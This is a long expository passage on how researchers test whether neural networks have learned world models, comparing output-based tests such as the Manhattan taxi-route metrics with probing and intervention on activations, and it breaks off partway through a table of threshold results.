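# Functional and mechanistic tests of whether a neural network has learned a world model

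## What a world model is, and two ways to test for one

A world model here means a neural network's implicit representation of the situation its data describes. A network trained on lists of chess moves is never shown the board, but it would predict legal moves better if it tracked where the pieces are. Researchers disagree about how to test whether a network has a world model. Some score its outputs and others examine its internal computations, and the two approaches have led to opposite conclusions about the same network.

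Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks to predict taxi directions in Manhattan. They wrote each route as an origin and a destination followed by a list of turns, and trained the networks to predict the next turn. The networks never received the street plan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the turns they predicted were legal nearly 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues concluded from the outputs that such a network was very far from having a map of Manhattan. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of such a network and found a highly faithful map.

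### Sequences, states and transitions

A sequence model takes a list of symbols, called tokens, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Engineers train it by next-token prediction, which means adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in the data. Language models learn this way from pieces of words. In the taxi data most tokens are compass directions, and in game data they are moves.

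A street with four corners, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, is enough to introduce the other terms. A taxi starts at corner 1, and each move takes it one corner east (E) or west (W). The state is everything about the past that matters for what can happen next, which here is just the taxi's corner number. A transition is the change of state that a move produces.

| Taxi at corner | after E | after W |
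|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | illegal |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | illegal | 3 |

A world like this is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It has finitely many states, and taking an action in a given state leads to exactly one next state. Computer scientists write the transitions as a function δ, for example δ(2, E) = 3. Illegal moves lead to a reject state that no action can leave. Manhattan's streets, chess and Othello are also DFAs, with far more states.

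The rides "E" and "E E W" both end at corner 2, so the same moves are legal after both. Corners 2 and 3 are harder to tell apart because both allow E and W as the next move. They differ only one step later, since "E E" is legal from corner 2 but runs off the end of the street from corner 3. A network that does implicit state tracking, meaning that it follows the state through a sequence without ever being shown it, would treat the two rides as equivalent while still distinguishing the two corners.

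Suppose a predictor starts with E and then always predicts the reverse of the last move. A taxi that has just gone east can always go back west, and vice versa, so every prediction is legal. The predictor gets a perfect score for legality without keeping any record of where the taxi is. Legal moves are harder to predict in Manhattan than on a single street, but the example shows why a high rate of legal turns doesn't settle whether a network has learned a world model.

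### Inside a transformer

The networks in this debate are mostly transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Training fixes the network's weights, which are the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the network computes for each input, so any trace of the taxi's current position would have to be in them.

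Each token has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which all the layers share. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives a compact account of how the layers use it. Attention reads the streams of the current token and all earlier ones, never later ones, and adds its result to the current stream. A second component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), reads only the current stream and adds its own result. For the token at position *i*, one layer therefore does this, leaving out some rescaling:

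h′ᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

new hᵢ = h′ᵢ + MLP(h′ᵢ)

The components only add to the stream, so at any layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier components have added (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). After the last layer, the network turns the final token's stream into probabilities for the next token.

This design has no dedicated place for "current corner" or "board". If a transformer tracks the state, it has to compute it from earlier moves using attention and the MLPs, and training alone determines where in the stream the result ends up and in what form. That can leave a lot to search, as in the Manhattan network that Beckmann and colleagues examined, which has 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 numbers for each token.

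### What each kind of test examines

A functional (or behavioural) test uses only a network's inputs and outputs. On the four-corner street, a researcher could feed in "E" and "E E W" and check whether the network allows the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues call their metrics "model-agnostic" because they depend only on sequences. Two networks that give the same probabilities for every sequence therefore get the same score, even if they compute those probabilities differently. A test is still functional if the researcher first trains the network further on a new task, as long as the score depends only on the resulting outputs.

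A mechanistic test examines or alters the activations or weights. The researcher might record the residual stream over many rides and train a probe, a simple classifier, to name the taxi's corner from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new rides, the corner is decodable. That leaves open whether the network makes any use of it. So the next step is an intervention: with the taxi at corner 3, change the activations until they encode corner 4, and see whether the network stops offering E. If it does, the encoded state is causally used. (The vocabulary can mislead, since some authors also speak of "probing" a network when they only give it carefully chosen inputs.)

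The two methods reflect a disagreement about what "world model" means. For Vafa and colleagues, a network has recovered the world if it allows all the legal sequences and no others, regardless of what happens inside it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, do not assume that even a perfectly accurate system has a world model. Their counterexample is a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a stored table of move sequences. They write that it seems unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game.

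The table is a fair counterexample, but it works only because tic-tac-toe is so small. Nobody could store a table of Othello games. A large collection of local rules that give the right answer almost everywhere is a harder case. A network that used such rules would do well on many functional tests, and whether it has a world model depends partly on how organized we require its internal workings to be.

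Mechanistic tests also have a weakness. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that a sufficiently flexible probe could work out the board itself from activations that hold only a compressed list of the moves, so the probe's success wouldn't show that the network represents the board.

### From mental models to game transcripts

In a 1943 book, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them ahead of events to guide its decisions. According to *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024), his main example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. The machine has the same relation between inputs and outputs as the tides, which sounds like a functional criterion. But *Modeling learner-controlled mental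 model learning processes by a second-order adaptive network model* (Bhalwankar and Treur, 2021) quotes another passage from the book, in which Craik requires a model that "works in the same way as the process it parallels", which is a claim about mechanism. Craik's account mixes these two criteria, which researchers now test separately.

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps something within bounds, like a thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 25 degrees. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that, despite its title, the theorem covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Their own replacement covers every good regulator, but its "model" consists of beliefs that an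 outside observer can consistently attribute to the regulator, and those beliefs may be trivial. Neither theorem shows that a system must contain a substantial model to succeed at a task.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, engineers built a world model directly into the agent. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces this approach to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990–91, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber split their agent into three parts. One network compressed each video frame, a second predicted the next compressed frame, and a tiny controller with 867 parameters chose the actions. In a car-racing game that counts as solved at an average score of 900, the controller averaged 632 with the first network alone and 906 with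 both. For another game, they trained the controller entirely in a simulation generated by the second network and then moved it to the real game.

When designers build a world model into an agent, no one needs a probe to find it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg contrast such built-in models with learned ones, and cite reports of map-like representations in navigation agents whose designers had built in no model. The designers of sequence models likewise specify only the prediction task, so researchers have to test whether the network has learned a world model.

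*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a network trained on chess moves keeps track of the board. The researchers chose chess because the true board after any list of moves is easy to compute, and they used a notation that names the square a piece leaves and then the square it reaches. For their functional test, they gave the network the moves of a partial game followed by a starting square, such as f1, and the network predicted where the piece on that square would go. If the piece is a white bishop and the network predicts g1, it has probably lost track of what kind of piece is on f1, since bishops cannot move sideways. If it predicts g2 while another white piece stands there, it has probably lost track of that other piece. After training on 200,000 games, the network located pieces and predicted legal moves with high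 accuracy.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, observed that the chess study had not explored internal representations, and did so using the simpler game of Othello. They asked whether a network's success came from "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between moves, or from an internal representation of the process that generates the moves. They trained a transformer on move lists and trained probes to read the board from its activations. When they then altered the activations, the predicted moves largely changed to match. Much of the later work on games, mazes and maps follows one of these two studies or combines them.

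### Other things called world models

The term "world model" now also covers a range of commercial products. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her company, World Labs, calls it one of the most overloaded terms in AI and sorts its uses by output. Renderers, such as Google's Genie 3, produce pixels for people to look at. Simulators produce geometry and physics that other programs can compute with, and planners produce actions. A survey also titled *World Models* (2026) found no universally accepted definition.

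In these uses, a world model is a whole system built to generate or simulate a world. In the debate about sequence models, it is something a network may have acquired while learning to predict. A system can be a world model in the first sense without having one in the second. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note in a footnote that a network of the kind Ha and Schmidhuber call a world model does not necessarily contain one by their definition. In an example from World Labs, a generated drone shot of a city may look flawless from above, but the buildings fall apart when someone tries to drive between them.

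### Why the answer matters

One reason to test for a world model is that having one may make a network more reliable under new conditions. Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training set, partly because malignant lesions there more often had a ruler beside them. That shortcut fails when rulers are no longer more common beside malignant lesions. Similarly, a taxi network that relied on common patterns of turns might fail when a road is closed, and Vafa and colleagues did find that detours badly damaged performance. A network with the right states and transitions would have the information it needs for routes unlike any in its data. It might still fail to use that information reliably, and Beckmann and colleagues treat learning a map and navigating reliably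 by it as distinct achievements.

The other reason is scientific. People usually build a navigation tool by surveying the streets first. Vafa and colleagues note that if a sequence model recovered the street plan from lists of turns, its users would get a map of the city without anyone having mapped it. Scientists already train sequence models on proteins, genes and chemical data, where a recovered "map" would be much more valuable. A faithful map inside the network could be valuable even if the network used it poorly, as long as someone could extract it.

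The tests described above require knowing the true state of the world. That is easy for chess or the streets of Manhattan, but impossible in a science that hasn't yet worked out the structure of what it studies. The true state is also unavailable for ordinary text, so most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial worlds, and any conclusion about large language models involves extrapolation.

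Mitchell's two essays are a good guide to that wider argument. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who holds that a network trained to predict text learns a compressed, usable representation of the world that produced the text. Researchers such as Subbarao Kambhampati instead attribute the success of language models to approximate retrieval from an enormous memory. Mitchell concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models was still lacking, and that the evidence from games and mazes was real but also compatible with large "bags of heuristics". She recommends specifying which questions one should be able to answer using a supposed model, and how much work it takes to get the answers. A flat map of the planets and a gravitational simulator are both models of the solar system, but only the simulator can show what would happen if the sun were heavier.

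## What each kind of test can prove in principle

Functional and mechanistic tests use different definitions of a learned world model, and a network can meet either one without meeting the other. Vafa and colleagues define it functionally, in terms of sequences, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it mechanistically, in terms of activations.

### Allowing exactly the legal sequences

For Vafa and colleagues, a sequence model recovers a DFA if, after every valid sequence, it allows exactly the continuations that the DFA allows. Write Lᵂ(q) for the set of continuations, of any length, that are valid from state q, and Lᵐ(s) for the set that model m can generate after sequence s. Recovery means:

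Lᵂ(q) = Lᵐ(s), for every valid state q and every sequence s that leads to q

On the four-corner street, the model must allow "W" and "E E" after either "E" or "E E W". It must reject "W W" and "E E E" after both, because they run off the ends of the street.

Proposition 2.3 in their paper shows that this is no harder than predicting one move at a time, even though continuations can be long. A model recovers the DFA if and only if it satisfies exact next-token prediction, meaning that after every valid sequence it gives positive probability to every legal next token and to no illegal one. Recovery implies exact next-token prediction because a single token is a continuation of length one. The converse holds because no action leads out of the reject state, so a continuation is valid exactly when each of its steps is legal. A model that gets every step right therefore generates a continuation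 exactly when it is valid.

The result depends on the words "exact" and "every". Vafa and colleagues show how little near-perfection guarantees with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Players drop disks into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. Suppose a model gives each column a probability of 1/7 whatever has happened so far. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, each can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of boards with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%. On all of those boards, a model with no information about the game gets the legal moves exactly right. A test can only catch it with continuations long enough to fill a column. (Vafa and colleagues build their own metrics on such continuations, using a classical result called the Myhill–Nerode theorem.)

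Trained networks give every token a nonzero probability, so under the literal definition they allow every illegal move. Vafa and colleagues therefore count a token as allowed only if its probability exceeds a threshold ε, and they check how much the results change with ε.

### Valid output without the whole language

A model can miss recovery by being unsound or incomplete. It is sound if everything it generates is valid, and complete if it can generate everything that is valid. The uniform Connect-4 model is complete but not sound. The street predictor that always reverses the last move is sound, but it is incomplete because it never allows two E moves in a row. The next-token test checks only a model's top prediction, so it can't detect incompleteness.

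Learning theory gives some reason to expect sound but incomplete models. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees the strings of an unknown language one by one and must eventually settle on the right language from a list of candidates. Gold proved that no learner can do this in general, and *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) notes that this is true even for the languages that finite automata produce. The reason is that examples can't rule out a guess that is too large. If a candidate street plan contains all the real streets plus one that doesn't exist, every real ride will still be consistent with it.

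In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan set the learner an easier task than identifying the language. After some finite point, every string it produces must be new and valid. They proved that this is possible for every countable list of candidate languages. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the algorithm, which forms a chain of candidates that fit the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and generates from a candidate far along the chain. The true language eventually joins the chain, and every candidate after it is a subset of it, so strings from those candidates are valid.

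Safe strings may all come from a small part of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that the definition lets the generator leave out valid strings, and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes the algorithm as trading breadth for validity. So a learner can eventually produce only valid strings without identifying the language. These are worst-case results in which an adversary chooses the order of the examples, whereas a network trained on random samples also gets information from how often each sequence occurs. The theorems show that soundness doesn't imply recovery, which leaves open whether a given network has recovered its world.

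### Reading the state from the activations

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg start by cutting the network at some layer. Its overall function then splits into f₁, which turns the input X into activations Z, and f₂, which turns Z into the output Y. The input itself comes from a world W through an observation function α. For the taxi, W is the actual ride and α records it as a list of moves. The world model M is a simplified picture of W, here just the corner number. The definition requires a modelling function φ from the world to M and a read-out function g from the activations to M, such that:

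φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))), for every situation w in the world

Suppose we run the first part of the network on the taxi's list of moves and apply the read-out to the activations. The activations contain a world model if the result matches, at least to a good approximation, the corner where someone standing in the street would see the taxi.

Both φ and g must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. A common choice for g is the class of linear functions, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Without the restriction to simple functions, the definition would be nearly empty because, as Mitchell noted about flexible probes, the read-out could work out the taxi's location itself.

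Even with simple functions, some matches are trivial, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add further conditions. They count a world model as "learned" only if no equally simple function computes it directly from the input. The street fails this condition because, for any legal ride, the corner number is 1 plus the number of Es minus the number of Ws, which is a linear function of the list of moves. A linear probe that finds the corner number inside a street network therefore doesn't show that the network learned it. Their own example is geography in language models, where simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of places. Finding such a map in a network's activations is therefore not enough to show that the network learned it.

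A world model is "emergent" if no simple function can recover it from the output either. We would expect a network whose task is to report a review's sentiment to represent that sentiment internally. A 2017 network that only predicted the next character of Amazon reviews is a more interesting case, because researchers found a single neuron in it that tracked the reviewer's sentiment.

The same neuron illustrates the "causal" condition. When the researchers fixed it at zero, the network generated negative continuations, and when they fixed it at one, it generated positive ones. This world model is causal but incomplete, since sentiment alone doesn't determine the next character. In a causally complete world model, M would entirely determine the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect this only in synthetic tasks.

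Finally, a "local" world model holds for only some situations. Their example is a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a narrow domain. It represented the current situation in that domain, but there was no evidence that the representation mattered for other text. They suspect that a local model is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

All of these conditions concern states. The definition deliberately leaves out transitions, which are half of what a DFA consists of.

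### Three networks that compute parity

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compare parity to a light switch that each 1 flips and each 0 leaves alone. The switch is a world with only two states, on and off. Three hypothetical networks each report the parity of a string.

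- Network A keeps a running bit and flips it at every 1.
- Network B waits until the end, counts all the 1s and then works out whether the count is odd.
- Network C has a stored answer for every string of up to 10 bits. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 of these, including the empty string.

Given the string 1011, A's bit takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1; B counts three 1s; and C looks up the answer. All three return 1, and they agree on every other string in the table, so comparing their outputs on those strings cannot tell them apart.

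| | A: running bit | B: count, then parity | C: stored table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any string of up to 10 bits | correct | correct | correct |
| 20 bits, four of them 1s | correct | correct | no entry |
| 20 bits, fifteen of them 1s | correct | correct if it can handle a count of 15 | no entry |
| Internal value that determines the answer | parity so far | number of 1s | identity of the string |

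Longer inputs reveal the table. There are 2,048 strings of exactly 11 bits, more than the whole table holds, and any fixed default answer is wrong on half of them. The counting network is harder to detect. If it learned which counts are odd only up to ten, it will handle long strings with at most ten 1s but may fail on strings with more. If it can handle any count, it gives the same output as the running-bit network on every string, so no functional test can tell them apart.

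Internal inspection can tell the two networks apart. Halfway through a string, the running-bit network (A) already holds the parity of the first half, while the counting network (B) has computed nothing yet. Interventions also give different results. Network A has only one bit to change, but network B has a count. Changing that count from three to four flips the answer, while changing it from three to five has no effect.

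Whether parity itself is present in network B depends on the read-out. If B stores the count as a single number, a linear read-out can't extract parity from it, because parity alternates as the count rises. If B runs the same algorithm but has a separate unit for each possible count, a linear read-out can extract parity by adding up the units for the odd counts.

The lookup table, network C, is a harder case for the definition. If C has one unit per stored string, a linear read-out can add up the units for the odd strings and get parity perfectly. Parity isn't a linear function of the raw bits, so C also passes the "learned" condition. (None of the three networks can pass "emergent", since parity is their output.) The definition therefore admits a lookup table, which is exactly what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wanted to exclude. In practice researchers would probably notice, because a probe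 trained on half the strings would have nothing to go on for the other half, and a random mapping of strings to 2,047 activations would do just as well as C's. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest the random mapping as a control, but it isn't part of their definition.

The converse case arises if network C also has a running bit like A's, but the bit isn't connected to anything. A probe can then read the correct parity from the network for strings of any length, while the network's answers still come from the table and fail from 11 bits on. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe the general case, in which one part of the activations contains a world model but the rest of the network uses only the other part. They consider this a realistic danger because some linear function of a large set of activations may well match a simple feature of the world by accident. An intervention shows that the bit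 is unused, since flipping it never changes the answer.

### Shortcuts through an automaton

Network B is close to what trained transformers appear to do. A recurrent network, which carries an updated state from each token to the next, can easily work like network A. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and handles all positions in parallel, so the obvious way to follow 100 moves would take 100 layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer needs far fewer. They call such solutions shortcuts.

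One layer is enough for parity, because attention can add up the 1s and the MLP can work out whether the total is odd. For automata in general, the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of the sequence length. The network can achieve this by combining moves before it works out any states. On a street, for example, "E E" shifts a taxi two corners east wherever it started. One round of computation can merge neighbouring moves into pairs, the next can merge the pairs into fours, and seven rounds cover 100 moves. For many automata, a fixed number of layers works at any length. For example, two layers are enough to track a taxi along a line of corners where it stays put if it tries to go past the end.

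These theorems show that shortcuts exist, but not that training finds them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs identified the states in new sequences with over 99% accuracy. The transformers trained on parity did worse when the share of 1s differed from the 50% in their training data, and they struggled with counts of 1s that had been rare in training. A recurrent network kept perfect accuracy. The transformers' errors are what one would expect if they were counting 1s, so well-chosen inputs can provide evidence about a mechanism. Liu and colleagues don't claim that their networks use the constructions from the proofs.

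A transformer may give the right state at every position without computing each state from the one before. A researcher whose mechanistic test looks only for a running bit, updated at each position, may therefore wrongly conclude that the network doesn't track the state.

### Worlds that are too hard to track

Merrill and colleagues asked which worlds a transformer cannot track. Earlier work had shown that transformers can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. Tracking five balls through an arbitrary series of swaps is probably outside this class, because the widely held conjecture TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ implies that it is. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it for series of every length. Merrill and colleagues proved the same limit for common state-space models, a rival architecture that looks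 recurrent.

Tracking a chess board is just as hard. They showed that 12 legal moves can swap two pieces on a specially arranged board, so anyone who could track every such game could also track the balls. The result applies to the notation that Toshniwal and colleagues used, which gives each move's start and end squares. So under the conjecture, no transformer of fixed depth can track the board exactly through games of every length.

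This matters less in practice than it may seem, because real games are finite and the depth required by the shortcut theorem grows only slowly with sequence length. In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, a one-layer recurrent network learned to compose permutations of five items at every length they tried, while transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew. A transformer might track the state perfectly for 50 moves and lose it at 500. Under Vafa and colleagues' definition, that would be a failure, while Li, Viégas and Wattenberg could call it a local world model.

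*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides tracking problems into four levels, using computer variables as an analogy. At the first level, a program sets each variable once. At the second, it can overwrite variables. At the third, it can update a variable from its own value, as parity requires, and at the fourth, it can swap variables with each other. Leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell steeply as sequences grew, and it was close to zero on the hardest problems. The paper also shows how much theorems about what networks can compute depend on their assumptions about arithmetic. An earlier proof that assumed exact calculation had ruled out parity for a family of recurrent networks, but the paper constructs a network in that family that computes parity by exploiting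 rounding.

### What an agent's choices give away

A network that predicts moves is not pursuing goals. For agents that do pursue them, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that sufficiently good performance guarantees a world model that an observer can extract. By a world model they mean an approximation of the transition probabilities P, each of which is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their agent receives goals with up to n steps, including choices between alternative series of steps. It achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Its choices then determine every transition probability with an error of at most:

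√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The extraction estimates the probability of each outcome from a series of the agent's choices. Suppose a taxi's attempt to go east from corner 2 succeeds 80% of the time. The tester gives the agent the goal of attempting this 50 times and succeeding either at most k times or more than k times, where its first action declares which. A competent agent picks "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It should switch at about k = 40, and 40/50 recovers the 80%. This goal has 101 steps, so for δ = 0.1 the error is at most about 6 percentage points. If every move has one certain result, each probability is 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero, so the map can be recovered exactly from the agent's choices.

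The theorem applies only to agents that plan ahead. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals that must be met right after its first action, its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Their main proof assumed an agent that never randomizes and sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions and reduced the number of goals the agent has to master, though the estimates are less accurate for agents that randomize.

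The theorem requires competence at long either-or goals. Although each taxi ride has a destination, a high rate of legal turns is not evidence that the taxi networks have this competence.

The theorem is also about behaviour, so a huge lookup table with the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not call the table a world model. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also acknowledge that an agent with an accurate map but poor planning would fail the competence requirement, so their method might miss a map that a probe could find.

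### How far the evidence can reach

A finite set of outputs can't by itself show which mechanism a network uses. Even if two networks agree on all strings of up to 10 bits, there are still 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible ways to answer the 11-bit strings. Knowing the network's size helps. Liu and colleagues trained on at most a million sequences of 100 symbols, and even with only two symbols there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of that length. No network could store an answer for each one, so high accuracy on new sequences rules out pure memorization. It still doesn't show whether the network updates a running bit or keeps a count. Testing unusual inputs may show this if the counting is imperfect, but otherwise only examining the internals can.

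Mechanistic findings depend instead on which read-outs the researcher allows. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrated this dependence with agents that have built-in world models. They discuss identifiability theorems, which specify when observations are enough to recover the true process behind them, but contribute a definition and experiments rather than a new theorem. They call a model faithful if its internal state preserves the full state of the world and if predicting the next internal state gives the same result as letting the world move on and encoding what happens. The second requirement adds the transitions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg left for later.

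In one experiment, a controller received the exact state of a simulated cart with a pole on it, but noise was added to the model's predictions of the next state. Linear and nonlinear probes both still read the state perfectly, even as the controller's performance fell. When the state was scrambled with a reversible nonlinear function, which loses no information, the linear probe did poorly even without noise, while the nonlinear probe still read the state perfectly. A linear probe may therefore fail only because of how the state is encoded, and a successful probe of either kind does not show that the model predicts the next state correctly.

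## Testing a trained network by its outputs

The simplest functional test of a world model is the next-token test. A researcher feeds a network the beginnings of many sequences and counts how often its top prediction is legal. As the cumulative Connect-4 example showed, a model can score over 99% while ignoring the board.

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. They base their metrics on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about when two histories lead to the same state.

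### Continuations that separate two states

Two sequences are equivalent if every continuation is either legal after both or illegal after both. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a deterministic finite automaton can describe a language if and only if its sequences fall into finitely many groups of equivalent sequences, and the smallest such automaton has one state per group. So for any two different states of this smallest automaton, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other.

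The continuation that distinguishes two states may be long. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two Connect-4 boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest continuation that is legal on only one of the boards has four moves, and the longest has 30. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal on both boards and so don't distinguish them.

The Myhill–Nerode interior of two states is the set of continuations that are legal from both. The boundary contains the shortest continuations that separate the states. Each is legal from the first state and stays legal from the second until its last move.

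A game with two columns, each two disks high, is small enough to list everything. Compare the empty board with a board that has one disk in column 1. Both allow either column as the next move, so their next moves can't distinguish them. The interior has eight sequences: 1, 2, 12, 21, 22, 122, 212 and 221. The boundary has six:

11, 121, 211, 1221, 2121, 2211

Each of these ends by dropping a second disk into column 1, which overfills the column if it held a disk at the start. Reversing the order of the states makes the boundary empty, because no continuation is legal from the board with one disk but illegal from the empty board.

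### Scoring compression and distinction

A network has a boundary too. Given two sequences s₁ and s₂, it consists of the shortest continuations that the network accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Write Bᵐ for this boundary and Bᵂ for the true one between the states q₁ and q₂ that the sequences lead to. As before, L is the set of accepted continuations, for the network (m) or the true world (W). Vafa and colleagues compare the boundaries with two measures:

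recall = the share of Bᵂ that lies in Lᵐ(s₁) but not in Lᵐ(s₂)

precision = the share of Bᵐ that lies in Lᵂ(q₁) but not in Lᵂ(q₂)

Recall measures how many of the true differences the network respects, and precision measures how many of the network's differences are real.

In the small game, a model that allows everything has a recall of 0, because it never accepts a continuation after one sequence and rejects it after another. A slightly better model might use only the last two moves, and reject a column if both went into it. This model accepts 11 from the empty board but rejects it after an opening move of 1, because 11 would then put three consecutive disks into column 1. It accepts the other five boundary sequences in both cases, so its recall is 1/6. Its precision is 1, because 11 is the only sequence it treats differently in the two cases, and that difference is real.

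Sequence distinction applies these two measures to pairs of different states. Sequence compression uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so recall is undefined, and a network scores 1 if its own boundary is also empty and 0 if it isn't. For example, the openings 12 and 21 both leave one disk in each column. The true game forbids the continuation 22 after either opening, but the two-move model accepts it after 21 and rejects it after 12, where the last 2 would be the third in a row. This is a compression error because the model treats the same board as two different states.

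A model that allows every continuation never makes a compression error, because it accepts the same continuations after every sequence. A high compression score is therefore weak evidence of a world model unless the distinction score is also high.

### The Manhattan networks

Vafa and colleagues started from New York taxi records for early 2014, which give each ride's pickup and drop-off points but not its route. They matched these points to the street plan, labelled each street with one of eight compass directions, and generated the routes themselves. They did this in three ways:

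- The shortest-paths set uses the shortest route for each ride, and has 2.9 million sequences (120 million tokens).
- For noisy shortest paths, they randomly lengthened the streets to imitate traffic, redrew these lengths 50 times, and found the shortest routes each time. This gave 31 million sequences (1.7 billion tokens).
- Random walks start at a random intersection and take random streets. This set has 91 million sequences (4.7 billion tokens).

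On each set they trained two transformers built like GPT-2, one with 89.3 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion, and analysed the one that did better on held-out data. That was the smaller network for shortest paths and the larger one for the other two sets.

The networks produced valid routes between new pairs of origins and destinations 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-paths network's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe identified the current intersection from the networks' activations more than 90% of the time.

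In this world, a state is a current intersection and a destination, so the 4,580 intersections give about 21 million states. For the compression test, the researchers picked a random state and walked backwards from it along random streets to get two different routes of equal length that end there. They then sampled 30 complete continuations from the network after the first route. The pair passed only if, after the second route, the network also gave every token of every continuation a probability above ε = 0.01. For distinction recall, they listed the true separating continuations of up to five moves.

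| Training data | Next-token test | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True street map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The next-token test can't rank these networks (the scores of 1.00 are rounded, and no network was perfect). Looking further ahead exposes more failures. The random-walks network scored 50% on the compression test with full continuations, but 100% when Vafa and colleagues restricted the test to a single next token.

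The training data partly explains the low scores in the first two rows. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the shortest route. In the previous section's terms, it would be sound but incomplete, and its distinction recall would be low however accurately it represented the streets. This doesn't explain poor compression, because the best remaining route depends only on the taxi's location and destination. But the test routes come from random walks, most of which look nothing like a shortest path. The researchers kept only routes whose every move had a probability above ε, which removes the strangest routes but doesn't make the rest typical. Neither problem applies to the network trained on random walks, so its compression score of 0.50 is the most informative number in the table.

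That score also depends on the strict rule that a single disagreement fails the pair. If the continuations average 50 moves, each pair involves 1,500 moves. If the network disagrees with itself on one move in 2,000, independently each time, only about 47% of pairs would pass. A network with a compression score of 0.50 therefore falls short of the standard Vafa and colleagues set, which is exact recovery of the automaton, but it may still treat the two routes alike at almost every step.

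### Where to draw the line between legal and illegal

The choice of the threshold ε also affects the scores. A turn with a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after another counts as a disagreement, though the two predictions are nearly identical. Vafa and colleagues repeated their tests with other thresholds, and for the random-walks network they found:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
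|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

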